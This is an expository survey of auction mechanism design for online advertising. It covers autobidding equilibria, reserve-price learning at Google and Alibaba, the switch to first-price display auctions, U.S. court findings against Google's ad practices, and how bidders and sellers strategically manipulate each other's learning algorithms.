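A target of 4 means at least $4 of sales per dollar of advertising. Within these limits, the algorithm doesn't try to save money. If the auction is truthful for profit-maximising bidders, the algorithm's best strategy is to bid the same multiple of the predicted value in every auction, so it needs to adjust only one number. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) explains that in GSP and first-price auctions, using different multiples in different auctions can do much better.

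The platform often predicts the values too. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) even assumes the platform can calculate exactly what each ad view is worth to an advertiser. In the bi-level problem, the platform can then compute the bids bₜ(a) by running its own bidding algorithm under mechanism a, without fitting a model to past bids. It still has to predict whether advertisers will change their targets and budgets, or leave. Outside companies also run some bidding algorithms, which the platform doesn't control.

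Replaying logged bids can mislead here as well. Suppose two advertisers each want to get at least as much total value as they spend. One ad view is worth $10 to the first and nothing to the second. Another is worth $5 to the first and $9 to the second, which bids $9. In second-price auctions without reserves, the first advertiser gets the $10 view for free, so its algorithm can pay $9 for the $5 view and still meet the target. The platform then sets each advertiser's reserve at 80% of its predicted value.

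| | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No reserves | $9 | $15 |
| Reserves, old bids | $17 | $15 |
| Reserves, after the algorithm adjusts | $15.20 to $17 | $19 |

If the bids stayed the same, the first advertiser would pay $17 for views worth $15, so its algorithm has to lower its bids. The second view then goes to the advertiser who values it more. These reserves raise both revenue and welfare, whereas in the two-bidder example a reserve always lowered welfare.

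Aggarwal and colleagues measure efficiency by liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to what its budget and target allow it to pay. In equilibrium, second-price auctions can lose up to half of the maximum liquid welfare. If the platform's estimates are always between 80% and 100% of the true values, using the estimates as reserve prices limits the loss to one sixth. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) studies bonuses added to bids for the same purpose. When every advertiser spends up to one of its limits, revenue equals liquid welfare, so the platform doesn't have to trade one off against the other.

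However, the algorithms may never reach an equilibrium. Aggarwal and colleagues describe cases in which two algorithms settle at different bids depending on where they start, and cases in which three cycle forever. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) examines these dynamics in repeated second-price auctions.

Advertisers might also misstate their limits. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) treats this as a game in which advertisers first report their limits and the algorithms then find an equilibrium. According to the Google survey, a second-price auction can reward a false report, while a first-price auction does not if each algorithm must bid the same multiple of value in every auction. This reverses the usual ranking of the two formats by truthfulness.

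### Auctions for automated bidders, 2025 and 2026

Alibaba's own design is for QuanZhanTui, a service that lets a seller pay to promote a product across all of a shopping site's listings, not only in its ad positions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Advertising*, set the objective as liquid welfare plus a weighted measure of user experience. They rank products by

m × (expected sales ÷ target) + κ × user experience,

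where κ is the weight on user experience. The seller pays its expected sales divided by its target, whatever its bid. If it wants $5 of sales per dollar and a view should bring $10 of sales, it pays $2. The platform's algorithm chooses m between 0 and 1, and lowers it for sellers who would exceed their budgets.

Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of these multipliers produces the best allocation for the platform's objective, and that sellers do best by reporting their true budgets and targets. A seller who reported a target of $4 would pay $2.50 for the same view and miss its real target, while one who reported $10 would pay only $1 but rank lower. The proof assumes that sellers care about sales within their limits and not about the dollar saved. A seller who wants profit might well overstate its target if its product already ranks high for user experience. The theory also requires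 perfect sales predictions, and the experiments are simulations.

Charging everyone the same price for the same ad views can cost a platform revenue. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives an example in which one advertiser values a day's views at $10 but has only $6, and another values them at $4 and has $4. With separate prices, the platform can sell 60% of the views to the first for $6 and 40% to the second for $1.60, for a total of $7.60. With one price, it can collect at most $6.

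Caragiannis and colleagues study an equilibrium in which the platform scales down each advertiser's bids until the advertiser's budget covers its spending, and the highest bid sets the price. The equilibrium revenue in the example is also $6. They prove that this revenue is always at least half of what separate prices could raise, and at least a quarter when campaigns arrive over time. Finding the best common prices exactly is computationally intractable in general. The guarantee assumes that reported values and budgets are true.

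Other designs handle advertisers' limits that the platform doesn't know. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) covers private budgets and targets by treating the auctions as a market in which each advertiser buys only items that meet its target at the going price. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (2026) considers return targets that must hold in every outcome, not just on average, and notes that earlier results for such targets assumed the platform knew them. Unlike a budget, a return target lets the most an advertiser will pay grow with what it wins.

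*Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) solves a bi-level problem directly. Its method sets all advertisers' bidding multiples together to maximise welfare, on condition that no advertiser would gain by changing its own. The method provably reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but that point may not be the best equilibrium.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PlatformBid*, tune the bidding algorithm and leave the auction's ranking and pricing unchanged. They argue that companies that both sell ads and bid for advertisers should judge these algorithms by platform revenue as well as advertisers' results, which means an advertiser would rely on a bidding algorithm that also serves the seller. An earlier benchmark tested one advertiser at a time against rivals' logged bids. In their benchmark, all 48 simulated advertisers can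 use the new algorithm at once and respond to one another, and a price floor keeps them from colluding on low bids. In a live test at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where several of the researchers work, their algorithm raised a measure called target cost by 0.68%.

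## Google: reserves in first-price auctions, and the court record on tuned prices

Alibaba could justify reusing old bids under a new rule by arguing that its auctions gave advertisers little reason to change them. Google and other exchanges that sell display ads, such as the banners on news sites, could no longer argue this after they switched from second-price to first-price auctions, where a reserve price affects how far bidders shade their bids (bid below what the ad is worth to them). Researchers at Google proposed measuring how bids change when the reserve changes slightly, without modelling why.

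### Why the exchanges changed format

On a display exchange, website owners, called publishers, sell each ad view in a separate auction while the page loads. Advertisers usually bid through software called a demand-side platform. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) reports that in publishers' second-price auctions the runner-up's bid often fell far short of the winner's, with a gap of up to 70% in some cases. Sellers tried to capture this gap with price floors, or reserves, which software adjusted in real time.

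Such floors can make truthful bidding a mistake. If an advertiser bids $5.00, its best rival bids $2.00 and the seller sets the floor at $4.90, the advertiser pays $4.90 instead of $2.00. If the floor follows the bid, the advertiser would have done better to bid less. Advertisers suspected that some sellers set floors after seeing the bids. First-price auctions removed this doubt about the price, because the winner pays its own bid. Google announced in March 2019 that its exchange would adopt them. Some other exchanges still offered second-price auctions when *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) appeared.

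A publisher that replayed its old second-price bids under first-price rules would have greatly overestimated its revenue. For the earlier two bidders, with values uniform between 0 and 1, the replay predicts that the average price will double from 1/3 to 2/3. In equilibrium, both bidders halve their bids and the average price stays at 1/3. This is an example of the revenue equivalence theorem, under which the two formats earn the same on average if bidders are alike, have independent values and play the equilibrium.

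### How real bidders adapted

Goke and colleagues studied four groups of publishers that switched to first-price auctions on Xandr's ad exchange. They compared each group's change in price per sold ad view with the change at publishers that had not yet switched. In a second method, they gave more weight to comparison publishers whose earlier prices had moved like those of the switching group.

| Switch | Publishers | First jump in price, simple comparison | First jump, weighted comparison | Later prices |
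|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | +73% | +43% | Mostly stayed higher until the comparison group also switched |
| September 2019 | 44 | +34% | +25% | Back near the old level after about 10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | +41% | +25% | Back near the old level after 4 to 15 weeks, depending on the method |
| June 2020 | 1 | +63% | none detected | Too uncertain to say |

Publishers told the demand-side platforms about the change, and every bid request stated the auction type, so bidders had not simply missed it. Goke and colleagues conclude that many bidders at first shaded their bids too little and then learned to shade more. In the two-bidder example, a 43% jump would mean bidding about 72% of value instead of the equilibrium 50%.

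In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used Xandr's own bidding algorithm than for the rest. Prices rose most for small bidders and least for medium-sized ones, so the increase did not consistently shrink or grow with bidder size. Goke and colleagues cite a study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer of one publisher that switched in early 2019. It found that bidders were still shading too little for about half of the ads three months later.

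Prices are indirect evidence of shading, because the Xandr data contain no losing bids, reserves or unsold ad views. If a publisher had raised its reserve on the day it switched, its price per sold view could have risen even if bidders made no mistakes. Revenue can also fall when the price rises. At the 44 publishers that switched in September 2019, the average price rose by 21% in the first month, but sales fell by 43% and revenue by 31%.

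Even so, short experiments can mislead. A publisher that tested first-price auctions for two weeks could have measured a large gain that disappeared within three months, because bidders responded slowly even though they knew the new rule from the first day.

### Shocks to the reserve

Feng and colleagues deal with a faster response. Exchanges normally send bidders the reserve along with the bid request, so a bidder can react in the same auction. A display exchange can observe this reaction directly, whereas Bing's researchers had to use an equilibrium condition to calculate how advertisers would change their bids.

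Starting from a reserve r, the seller uses a slightly higher reserve r⁺ in n randomly chosen auctions and a slightly lower one r⁻ in another n. A typical shock is 10% either way. The estimated slope of revenue is

(average revenue at r⁺ − average revenue at r⁻) ÷ (r⁺ − r⁻).

The seller raises the reserve in proportion to the slope if the slope is positive, lowers it if the slope is negative, and then runs the next pair of shocks. The comparison is valid however bidders choose their bids, so the seller doesn't need to know their values or assume the bidders are in equilibrium. Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, contrast this use of experiments with methods that calculate how the equilibrium changes.

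The difficulty is that the slope estimate is noisy. Suppose the two uniform bidders follow their equilibrium strategies and the current reserve is 0.25. Reserves of 0.275 and 0.225 bring in 0.381 and 0.369 on average, so the true slope is about 0.25. But with 50 auctions at each reserve, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 and has the wrong sign nearly a third of the time. Larger shocks would reduce the noise, but the estimate would then cover a wider range of reserves, and the seller would have to move further from its chosen reserve.

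### Splitting revenue in two

To reduce the noise, Feng and colleagues write expected revenue as

R(r) = r × D(r) + E(r).

D(r) is the probability that at least one bidder's value reaches the reserve, so r × D(r) is what the seller would collect if every winner paid exactly r. E(r) is the average amount by which the winning bid exceeds the reserve, counting unsold items as zero. For the two uniform bidders, the parts are:

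| Reserve | Demand part, r × D(r) | Bidding part, E(r) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.141 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.042 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0.328 | 0.005 | 0.333 |

The demand part is easier to estimate. A bidder whose value is above the reserve has a reason to meet it, so D(r) is the share of auctions that receive a valid bid. D(r) depends on values, which Feng and colleagues expect to change less than bidding habits, and it can only fall as the reserve rises. The seller can therefore fit a smooth curve to the results of all earlier rounds instead of relying on the latest few auctions. The drawback is bias, because a curve of the wrong shape gives the wrong slope however much data the seller has.

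High bids add noise and may carry little information about the reserve, so Feng and colleagues propose two ways of removing them from the bidding part. The first, bid truncation, assumes that a bidder that would have bid above the reserve anyway ignores it, and that one that would have bid less raises its bid exactly to the reserve if its value allows. Under this assumption, a bidder that offers $3.00 when the reserve is $0.90 would also offer $3.00 when it is $1.10. Its bid exceeds the reserve by $2.10 in the first case and $1.90 in the second, so the seller can record a change of −$0.20 without observing the second bid.

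If this model is correct, the method adds no bias, and the variance of the bidding part is at most 1/(4n) even for tiny shocks. The bound for the plain comparison is 1/(2n(r⁺ − r⁻)²), which grows rapidly as the shocks shrink. But if bidders bid up to ε above the reserve to stay competitive, the bias can be as large as 2ε/(r⁺ − r⁻), so small shocks magnify the model's error.

The second method, quantile truncation, sorts the bids in each of the two samples and drops the same top share from each, 20% in the experiments. It assumes only that bidders with higher values bid more and react less to the reserve. Dropping the top bids causes some bias because it omits any reaction among them, but the seller can estimate a limit on this bias from the change in bids at the cut-off. Keeping more bids reduces the bias but increases the noise.

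The uniform bidders show how much this choice matters. In equilibrium even the highest bids rise with the reserve, and bid truncation ignores that increase. At a reserve of 0.25, with the demand curve known exactly, the three estimates average:

| Method for the bidding part | Average estimated slope of revenue |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0.25 |
| Quantile truncation, leaving out the top 20% | 0.20 |
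| Bid truncation | −0.06 |

Bid truncation would lead the seller to lower the reserve, although the best reserve is 0.5. More data would only make the seller more confident in the mistake. The method uses measured bids, but it also assumes a model of how bidders behave, and that model causes the error.

### The experiments

Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of 100 auctions each and repeated each simulation 50 times. The first set of tests used uniform bids and four assumptions about how bidders respond. The figures below give average revenue over the first 50 rounds as a share of the maximum. Both truncation methods use a fitted demand curve.

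| Assumed response | Plain comparison | Bid truncation | Quantile truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bids rise exactly to the reserve | 86.7% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Low bids rise to slightly above the reserve | 86.4% | 85.1% | 87.1% |
| One bidder in ten ignores the reserve | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Two bidders in equilibrium | 95.5% | 93.5% | 96.4% |

Quantile truncation did best each time, but its lead over the plain comparison was never more than three percentage points and was within the margin of error in some rows. In equilibrium, bid truncation did worse than the plain comparison, as the example suggests. When bidders ignored the reserve, every method lowered it almost to the minimum allowed, which is the right choice for such bidders.

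The second set of tests used a day of winning bids from each of 20 large publishers on Google's exchange. For 19 of them, revenue had a single peak as the reserve varied. When there is more than one peak, a method that follows the slope can get stuck on a lower one. The plain comparison eventually reached at least 95% of maximum revenue for every publisher. Over the first 50 rounds, quantile truncation with a fitted demand curve earned more than the plain comparison for 15 publishers and less for five. Bid truncation with the same kind of curve earned more for 19. Bid truncation had an advantage because Feng and colleagues simulated bidders who behaved exactly as it assumes.

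So no real bidder responded to a reserve in these tests. The researchers also assumed that bidders would offer only 30% of their value if there were no reserve. A logged bid of $0.30 then stands for a value of $1.00, which leaves the seller a lot of room to raise the price. If bidders shade as little as those on Xandr seem to have done at first, a high reserve will drive many more of them away. The results are good evidence about how quickly each method finds the best reserve in a given market, but not about how much a publisher would gain over its existing reserve, because that depends on how real bidders respond.

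A live test would settle that for immediate reactions. Slower reactions are harder to detect because bidders would adjust to the mixture of high and low reserves, as in the auction tests that Chawla and colleagues studied. Suppose a higher reserve raises bids within seconds but leads some advertisers to move their budgets elsewhere after a month. The seller would keep raising the reserve because of the first effect. It would notice the second only as a general fall in bids, which it could not trace to its own decisions. To measure both effects, the seller could hold different reserves for several months on groups of publishers that share few advertisers.

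### What the search court found

By taking their budgets elsewhere, advertisers can limit what a revenue-maximising seller gains. Myerson's reserve, which Yahoo used, is the price a seller without competitors would post to a single buyer, so whether such prices last depends partly on customers' alternatives. Two American courts have examined how much choice Google's customers had.

The first case concerned search. In its opinion of August 5, 2024, quoted in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, the court found that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", meaning prices above the level that competition would allow. It also found that Google had profitably raised prices substantially above that level, so any resulting cuts in bids or spending were too small to cancel the gain. This finding is about the overall outcome,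 so an auction designer can't use it to estimate how strongly advertisers react to a particular rule change.

The court also found that Google's text ads had become worse in two ways. Advertisers received less information in reports on the searches that triggered their ads, and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching, which shows ads on searches related to the chosen keyword. In the behaviour models from Microsoft and Baidu, advertisers learn about a new auction rule from performance reports, which the platform writes. An advertiser that can't tell which searches brought expensive clicks can't lower its bids for those searches alone, so less detailed reports can weaken advertisers' response to a price increase.

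The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard evidence on remedies in April and May 2025 and issued its remedies opinion, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), on September 2. Each side submitted a proposed final judgment on September 17, according to a brief by Google (2025).

### What the ad technology court found

The second case concerned display ads on the open web. In its 2025 opinion, *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC*, a different federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges, where Google owns AdX, and for publisher ad servers, the software that publishers use to choose among offers. It also found that Google had unlawfully tied the two products. The plaintiffs failed to prove a third market, for advertiser ad networks.

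Until 2019, publishers that held an auction among other exchanges had to enter the winning bid as a price floor for AdX. The court found that this arrangement, called Last Look, let AdX adjust its bid after learning its rivals' best offer. If that offer was $2.00, an AdX buyer with a value of $3.00 could win by bidding $2.01, but might have bid $2.50 without this information. A reserve that reveals a rival's bid can therefore lower the buyer's bid, an effect that the model behind bid truncation leaves out.

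AdX also varied its fee from one ad view to the next. The fee averaged about 20%, but it was lower when rival exchanges had made high offers and higher when they had not. Suppose an AdX buyer pays $1.00 for each of two ad views, and the best rival offers to the publisher are $0.83 and $0.60.

| | AdX fees of 20% and 20% | AdX fees of 15% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Rival wins, publisher gets $0.83 | AdX wins, publisher gets $0.85 |
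| Second view | AdX wins, publisher gets $0.80 | AdX wins, publisher gets $0.75 |
| Publisher's total | $1.63 | $1.60 |
| AdX's total fees | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The average fee is 20% either way, but the variable fee doubles AdX's income and takes a sale from its rival. The court found that the policy helped AdX's advertisers win more auctions and reduced other exchanges' scale and revenue.

Google also owned DV360, a large demand-side platform. In Project Poirot, which began in 2017, DV360 lowered its bids on exchanges other than AdX. Under the first version, its advertisers spent 9% more on AdX and 10% less elsewhere. After the second version, in late 2018, some bids on other exchanges fell by as much as 90%, and AdX's main competitors lost an average of 15% of their revenue from DV360's advertisers. A rival exchange that fitted a behaviour model to its logs from this period would have been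 modelling, in part, Google's decisions about where to lower bids.

When Google gave up Last Look in 2019, it introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which prohibited publishers from setting a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges. Many publishers had set higher floors for AdX to reduce their dependence on Google or to keep out low-quality ads. The court found that the new rules increased AdX's sales and revenue and reduced those of other exchanges. Revenue per ad view fell for at least one major publisher, the Daily Mail. Publishers could still tune their reserves, but only within limits set by Google, which also represented many of the bidders.

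Google presented these rules and the end of Last Look as parts of one reform, and argued that both made auctions safer and simpler. The court noted that publishers could still set higher floors for other exchanges than for AdX, so the rules did not require equal treatment. Google also argued that the court should treat all the technology connecting advertisers and publishers as one two-sided market, and should include ads in apps, on social media and in videos. The court rejected this wider definition for ad servers and exchanges because publishers could not readily replace display ads on their own websites with those alternatives.

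The opinion contains evidence about how publishers respond to the exchange's fees, which auction models usually leave out. A Google study found that changes in AdX's prices had limited effect on its customers' behaviour. Google also estimated internally that charging 20% more for its ad server would add at least $40 million to net revenue. Google kept 99 of the ad server's 100 largest publisher customers in the years after it imposed restrictions that many of them disliked. The court treated this weak response as evidence of market power, and left the remedies to a later hearing.

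## Bidders who manipulate a seller that learns

A fitted behaviour model, such as the Markov model of He and colleagues, treats each bid as a reaction to past results. But a bidder that expects the seller to learn from its bids has a reason to change them even before its results change, because its current bids help set future prices.

### Bidding half the value

Suppose a seller repeatedly offers items to a single buyer, whose value for each new item is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. From time to time, the seller resets the price to the one that would have earned the most on the buyer's past bids. Any bid at or above the price buys the item at that price. If the price were fixed, the buyer could do no better than to bid their true value.

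If the buyer bids its value, the item sells at price p with probability 1 − p, and revenue p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5. If the buyer always bids half its value, its bids run from 0 to 0.5. The item then sells at price p with probability 1 − 2p, and revenue p(1 − 2p) is highest at p = 0.25.

| Buyer's bid | Learned price | Revenue per item | Buyer's surplus per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
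| Half its value | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The buyer gets the same items in both cases, those worth at least 0.5 to it, so welfare does not change. Shading moves half of the seller's revenue to the buyer, and the seller's revenue forecast would still be correct. More data would not help the seller, because a truthful buyer whose values ran from 0 to 0.5 would submit the same bids.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, point out that a single buyer can bid a tiny amount whenever its value exceeds that amount. The learned reserve price then falls almost to zero, and the buyer wins nearly every item.

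A buyer that shades its bids loses profit at first, because it must start before the price falls. While the price is still 0.5, a buyer that bids half its value wins nothing and gives up 0.125 per item. Once the price is 0.25, it gains 0.125 more per item than a truthful buyer would. If the seller takes L rounds to learn and the buyer discounts profit by a factor of γ per round, shading is more profitable in the long run when γ^L is above ½, meaning that a profit delayed by L rounds keeps more than half its worth.

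### Bidders who move first

Tang and Zeng (2016), in *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, study the same problem with several bidders. Each bidder chooses a distribution and bids as if its values came from it. The seller estimates the distributions from the bids and runs Myerson's optimal auction, which sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value if that value is positive. Tang and Zeng look for an equilibrium in the bidders' choices of distribution, which they see as the end point of a long process in which the seller keeps re-estimating and the bidders keep adjusting.

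For two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, one equilibrium is for both to imitate a uniform distribution between ¼ and ½. A bidder with value v bids (1 + v)/4, and the seller calculates its virtual value as

2 × (1 + v)/4 − ½ = v/2,

which is exactly what the bidder would bid in a first-price auction. Tang and Zeng prove that this holds in general. A bidder that chooses its distribution is in effect choosing its virtual value, and its average payment is the same as if it paid that virtual value whenever it won. Myerson's auction therefore earns what a first-price auction without a reserve would earn. In the example, the bidders undo the whole effect of the optimal reserve, so revenue falls back from 5/12 to 1/3 and each bidder's gain doubles.

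A bidder with a value of 0.10 bids 0.275, so it loses money if it wins. Bidding this high is still worthwhile because it narrows the range of bids, so the reserve that the seller calculates to be best excludes nobody.

A lone manipulator can gain more by bidding close to zero every time while its rival bids truthfully. The rival's virtual value is negative whenever its value is below ½, so the manipulator wins half the items for almost nothing and gains ¼ on average instead of 1/12.

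Estimating the distributions doesn't help the seller in a second-price auction with a reserve either. Tang and Zeng prove that if bidders are alike and may imitate only distributions whose virtual values rise with value, the seller earns exactly as much in a symmetric equilibrium as it would with no reserve. These results require bidders to know one another's true distributions and to keep up the imitation for as long as the seller is watching. Tang and Zeng suggest that bidders could instead learn which distribution to imitate by trial and error.

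Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, tested a procedure of that kind. Auction theory usually has the seller move first, by announcing the rules, and the bidders respond. Here a bidder moves first by choosing how to turn its values into bids, and the seller responds with the auction that looks best on those bids. The bidder does not know how the seller computes the auction. It learns by experiment:

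1. Draw several multipliers at random around a current average.
2. For each one, bid the multiplier times the value, and let the seller train its auction on the bids.
3. Record the profit in the resulting auction.
4. Shift the average towards the multipliers that earned more.

The simulated sellers learned revenue-maximising auctions with neural networks designed by other researchers. One bidder shaded its bids, the others bid their true values, and all values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

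| Setting | Shading bidder's gain, before and after | Seller's revenue, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One item, two bidders | 0.083 → 0.169 | 0.417 → 0.304 |
| One item, three bidders | 0.057 → 0.100 | 0.530 → 0.460 |
| Two items, two bidders | 0.149 → 0.306 | 0.882 → 0.696 |
| Two items, three bidders | 0.096 → 0.148 | 1.034 → 0.985 |

With two items, the bidder's gain rose by 54% against two rivals and more than doubled against one. The paper's introduction gives the 54% increase for two bidders, but its detailed results show it for three. A bidder gains less from manipulation as competition grows, because the reserve then matters less.

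A more flexible way of shading bids can benefit both the bidder and the seller. With one item and two bidders, it gave the bidder a gain of 0.181 and left the seller with 0.368, both higher than with a simple multiplier. A multiplier scales the reserve down along with the bids, so the bidder still loses every item it values below 0.5, as in the half-bidding example. The flexible strategy raises low bids enough for some of those sales to go through.

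These figures leave out the cost of experimenting, although Nedelec and colleagues describe how to include it. The bidder also has to wait for the seller to retrain. In the two-item experiments the seller retrained about 50 times, which would take a year at one retraining a week. At Alibaba's pace of one every 15 minutes, it would take half a day, but a single advertiser supplies only a small part of Alibaba's data.

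### Selling to an impatient buyer

One reply is that buyers may not be patient enough to manipulate. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study a seller that offers one price per round to the same buyer, because a fair number of ad exchange auctions have only one bidder. They first explain why ordinary regret is the wrong measure for the seller. If the buyer rejects every price above one cent, then one cent really is the best fixed price in hindsight, and a seller that ends up there has no regret. They define strategic regret instead as

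(revenue from the best fixed price if the buyer were truthful) − (revenue the seller actually gets).

The buyer knows the seller's algorithm and chooses the best response to it. The buyer weights profit in round t by γ^(t−1). The sum of these weights is called the buyer's horizon, and over many rounds it is about 1/(1 − γ).

For a buyer whose value never changes, the seller can start at a price of 1, multiply the price by a number β slightly below 1 after each rejection, and leave it alone after each purchase. Waiting for a lower price costs the buyer some purchases now, and each rejection lowers the price only a little, so an impatient buyer soon starts to buy. With a value of 0.5, a million rounds and β = 0.999, the bound that Amin and colleagues prove limits the seller's loss to these shares of the maximum:

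| γ per round | Buyer's horizon | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 50% |

When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can use phases that double in length. At the start of each phase, the seller tries every price on a list for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the buyer does, and then charges the price that earned the most for the rest of the phase. Trying each price for longer gives better estimates. It also means the buyer loses more by lying, because it has to turn down more good offers before it gets a lower price.

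Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a buyer against whom strategic regret is at least one twelfth of the buyer's horizon. If the buyer does not discount future rounds, this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round falls toward zero. A seller could still learn the buyer's values by offering random prices that do not depend on the buyer's answers, but using what it learned would give the buyer a reason to lie.

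Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient because an ad loses its value soon after a film opens or a shopper looks at a product. But γ discounts profit from one auction to the next, and they note that one buyer may want thousands of ad views a day. At 1,000 auctions a day, a γ of 0.999 makes a profit tomorrow worth 37% as much as the same profit today. Few advertisers are likely to be that impatient, and even if they were, the seller could still lose half its revenue under the guarantee. Nedelec and colleagues call the difference in patience between buyers and seller artificial.

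### Learning from other bidders

When several bidders compete, the seller can set each bidder's reserve price from the others' bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh study this approach for bidders who care equally about all future rounds. A seller with only one such bidder can't succeed.

The first example is a second-price auction with a common reserve learned from all bidders' past bids. Two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1. One bids truthfully, and the other shades its bid to 0.378 whenever its value is between 0.378 and 0.667. The learned reserve falls from 0.5 to 0.378, and the shading bidder's gain rises by over 30%, from 0.083 to 0.109. Revenue drops from 0.417 to 0.383, which erases more than 40% of the revenue the reserve had added.

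Personal reserves set from rivals' bids remove this incentive, as they would have at Yahoo. But a bidder can still manipulate the auction by raising its rivals' reserves. Suppose the item goes to the highest bidder among those who meet their reserves. A bidder that bids 1 whenever its value is at least ½ pushes its rival's reserve to 1, which shuts the rival out. The bidder can then buy every item worth at least ½ to it for ½, and its average gain rises by half, from 1/12 to 1/8.

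The seller can keep bidding truthful by adding a further rule that only the highest bidder can win, and that nobody gets the item if that bidder bids below its reserve. A bidder then gains nothing by shutting out a rival, because the items the rival would have won stay unsold. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that bidding truthfully is a best response when the others do so, and that revenue approaches that of the best fixed reserve when all bidders' values follow the same distribution. They suggest that a few thousand past auctions may be enough data.

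The proof has a small gap because a bidder whose value is below its reserve loses nothing by bidding any other amount below that reserve. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh close the gap by occasionally setting all reserves to zero without warning.

The method also needs bidders with similar values. If one bidder's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0.3 and 1.3, revenue is 3.9% below the maximum. The loss is much larger if the second bidder's values range from 0 to 10. The first bidder then faces a reserve of 5 and never wins, while the second faces a reserve of 0.50, which is based on the first bidder's bids. The seller earns about 0.58 per item, but would earn 2.50 by offering it only to the second bidder at a price of 5. Nedelec and colleagues object that optimised reserves are worth the most in markets with one dominant buyer.

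A common reserve can still work if each bidder supplies a small enough share of the data. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020) consider a seller that first runs truthful auctions to collect bids, then uses ERM to set a reserve for later auctions. They prove that if each bidder takes part in a limited number of auctions, the most a bidder can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the total number of bids grows.

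A bidder's influence on the learned reserve shrinks slowly as its share of the bids falls, because revenue changes little near the best reserve, so a small change in the bids can move the learned reserve a long way. If the other bids are truthful and uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder that supplies 1% of all bids can lower the reserve from 0.50 to 0.434 by bidding 0.434 every time. With 0.01% of the bids, it can still lower the reserve to 0.493. The guarantee therefore requires a very large number of bids. For values between 1 and D, the number must be much larger than D¹¹, which is 100 billion when D is 10.

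### A seller that exploits learning bidders

A seller can also exploit bidders that use learning algorithms. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues, who showed that a seller who knows that a bidder uses one of several common no-regret algorithms can take the bidder's entire surplus by changing the auction over time. Evidence that advertisers on Bing behave much like low-regret learners prompted their work.

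Low regret can fail to protect a buyer. Suppose an item is worth $1 to the buyer in half the rounds and $2 in the other half. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of $1 per round, whether the seller charges $1 and sells every time or charges $2 and sells half the time. The buyer decides whether to buy before it learns the price. It keeps a separate running total of its profit for each value, and keeps buying when the item has that value as long as the total is positive.

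The seller gives the item away for 100 rounds and then charges $3 for 200 rounds. In the free rounds, the buyer builds up a profit of $50 at the low value and $100 at the high one. After that, it loses $2 on each low-value purchase and stops after 25. It loses $1 on each high-value purchase and makes 100. The seller collects 125 × $3 = $375, or $1.25 per round. The buyer ends with no net profit, yet it has no regret, because neither always buying nor never buying at a given value would have left it better off.

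A buyer may not be able to protect itself just by refusing ever to pay more than its value. Zhao reports that Braverman and colleagues also found that a seller can beat Myerson's revenue in repeated first-price auctions, where winners never pay more than they bid, by changing only the reserve price.

In Zhao's remedy, the algorithm learns what share of the bidder's values, counted from the lowest up, gets each possible bid, rather than a separate bid for each value. For example, the lowest 40% of values might get a bid of 0, the next 40% a bid of ½ and the top 20% a bid of 1. The algorithm adjusts each share according to how a small change in it would have affected profit.

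In the example, the buyer would keep a single running total. Each free round would add only $1 to it, the value of the buyer's least valuable purchases, because a small change in the shares would affect only those purchases. At a price of $3, the total falls by $2 per round, so the buyer stops after 50 rounds. The seller has then collected $150 in 150 rounds, no more than the best fixed price would have earned.

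Zhao proves that any no-regret algorithm becomes robust when it learns this way. If all the bidders learn this way, the seller's average revenue can exceed Myerson's only by an amount that shrinks to zero, even if the seller changes the auction every round. The proof requires that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that bidding zero costs nothing. It compares each round's auction with a truthful one, which can't earn more than Myerson's, and shows that the bidders' regret limits the total difference in revenue.

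Bidders need to know their own value distributions, and in Zhao's model they see all the bids and the auction's rules after each round, whereas search advertisers usually see only a performance report. The guarantee limits the seller's revenue to that of an optimal auction, which already favours the seller, so bidders may still do badly.

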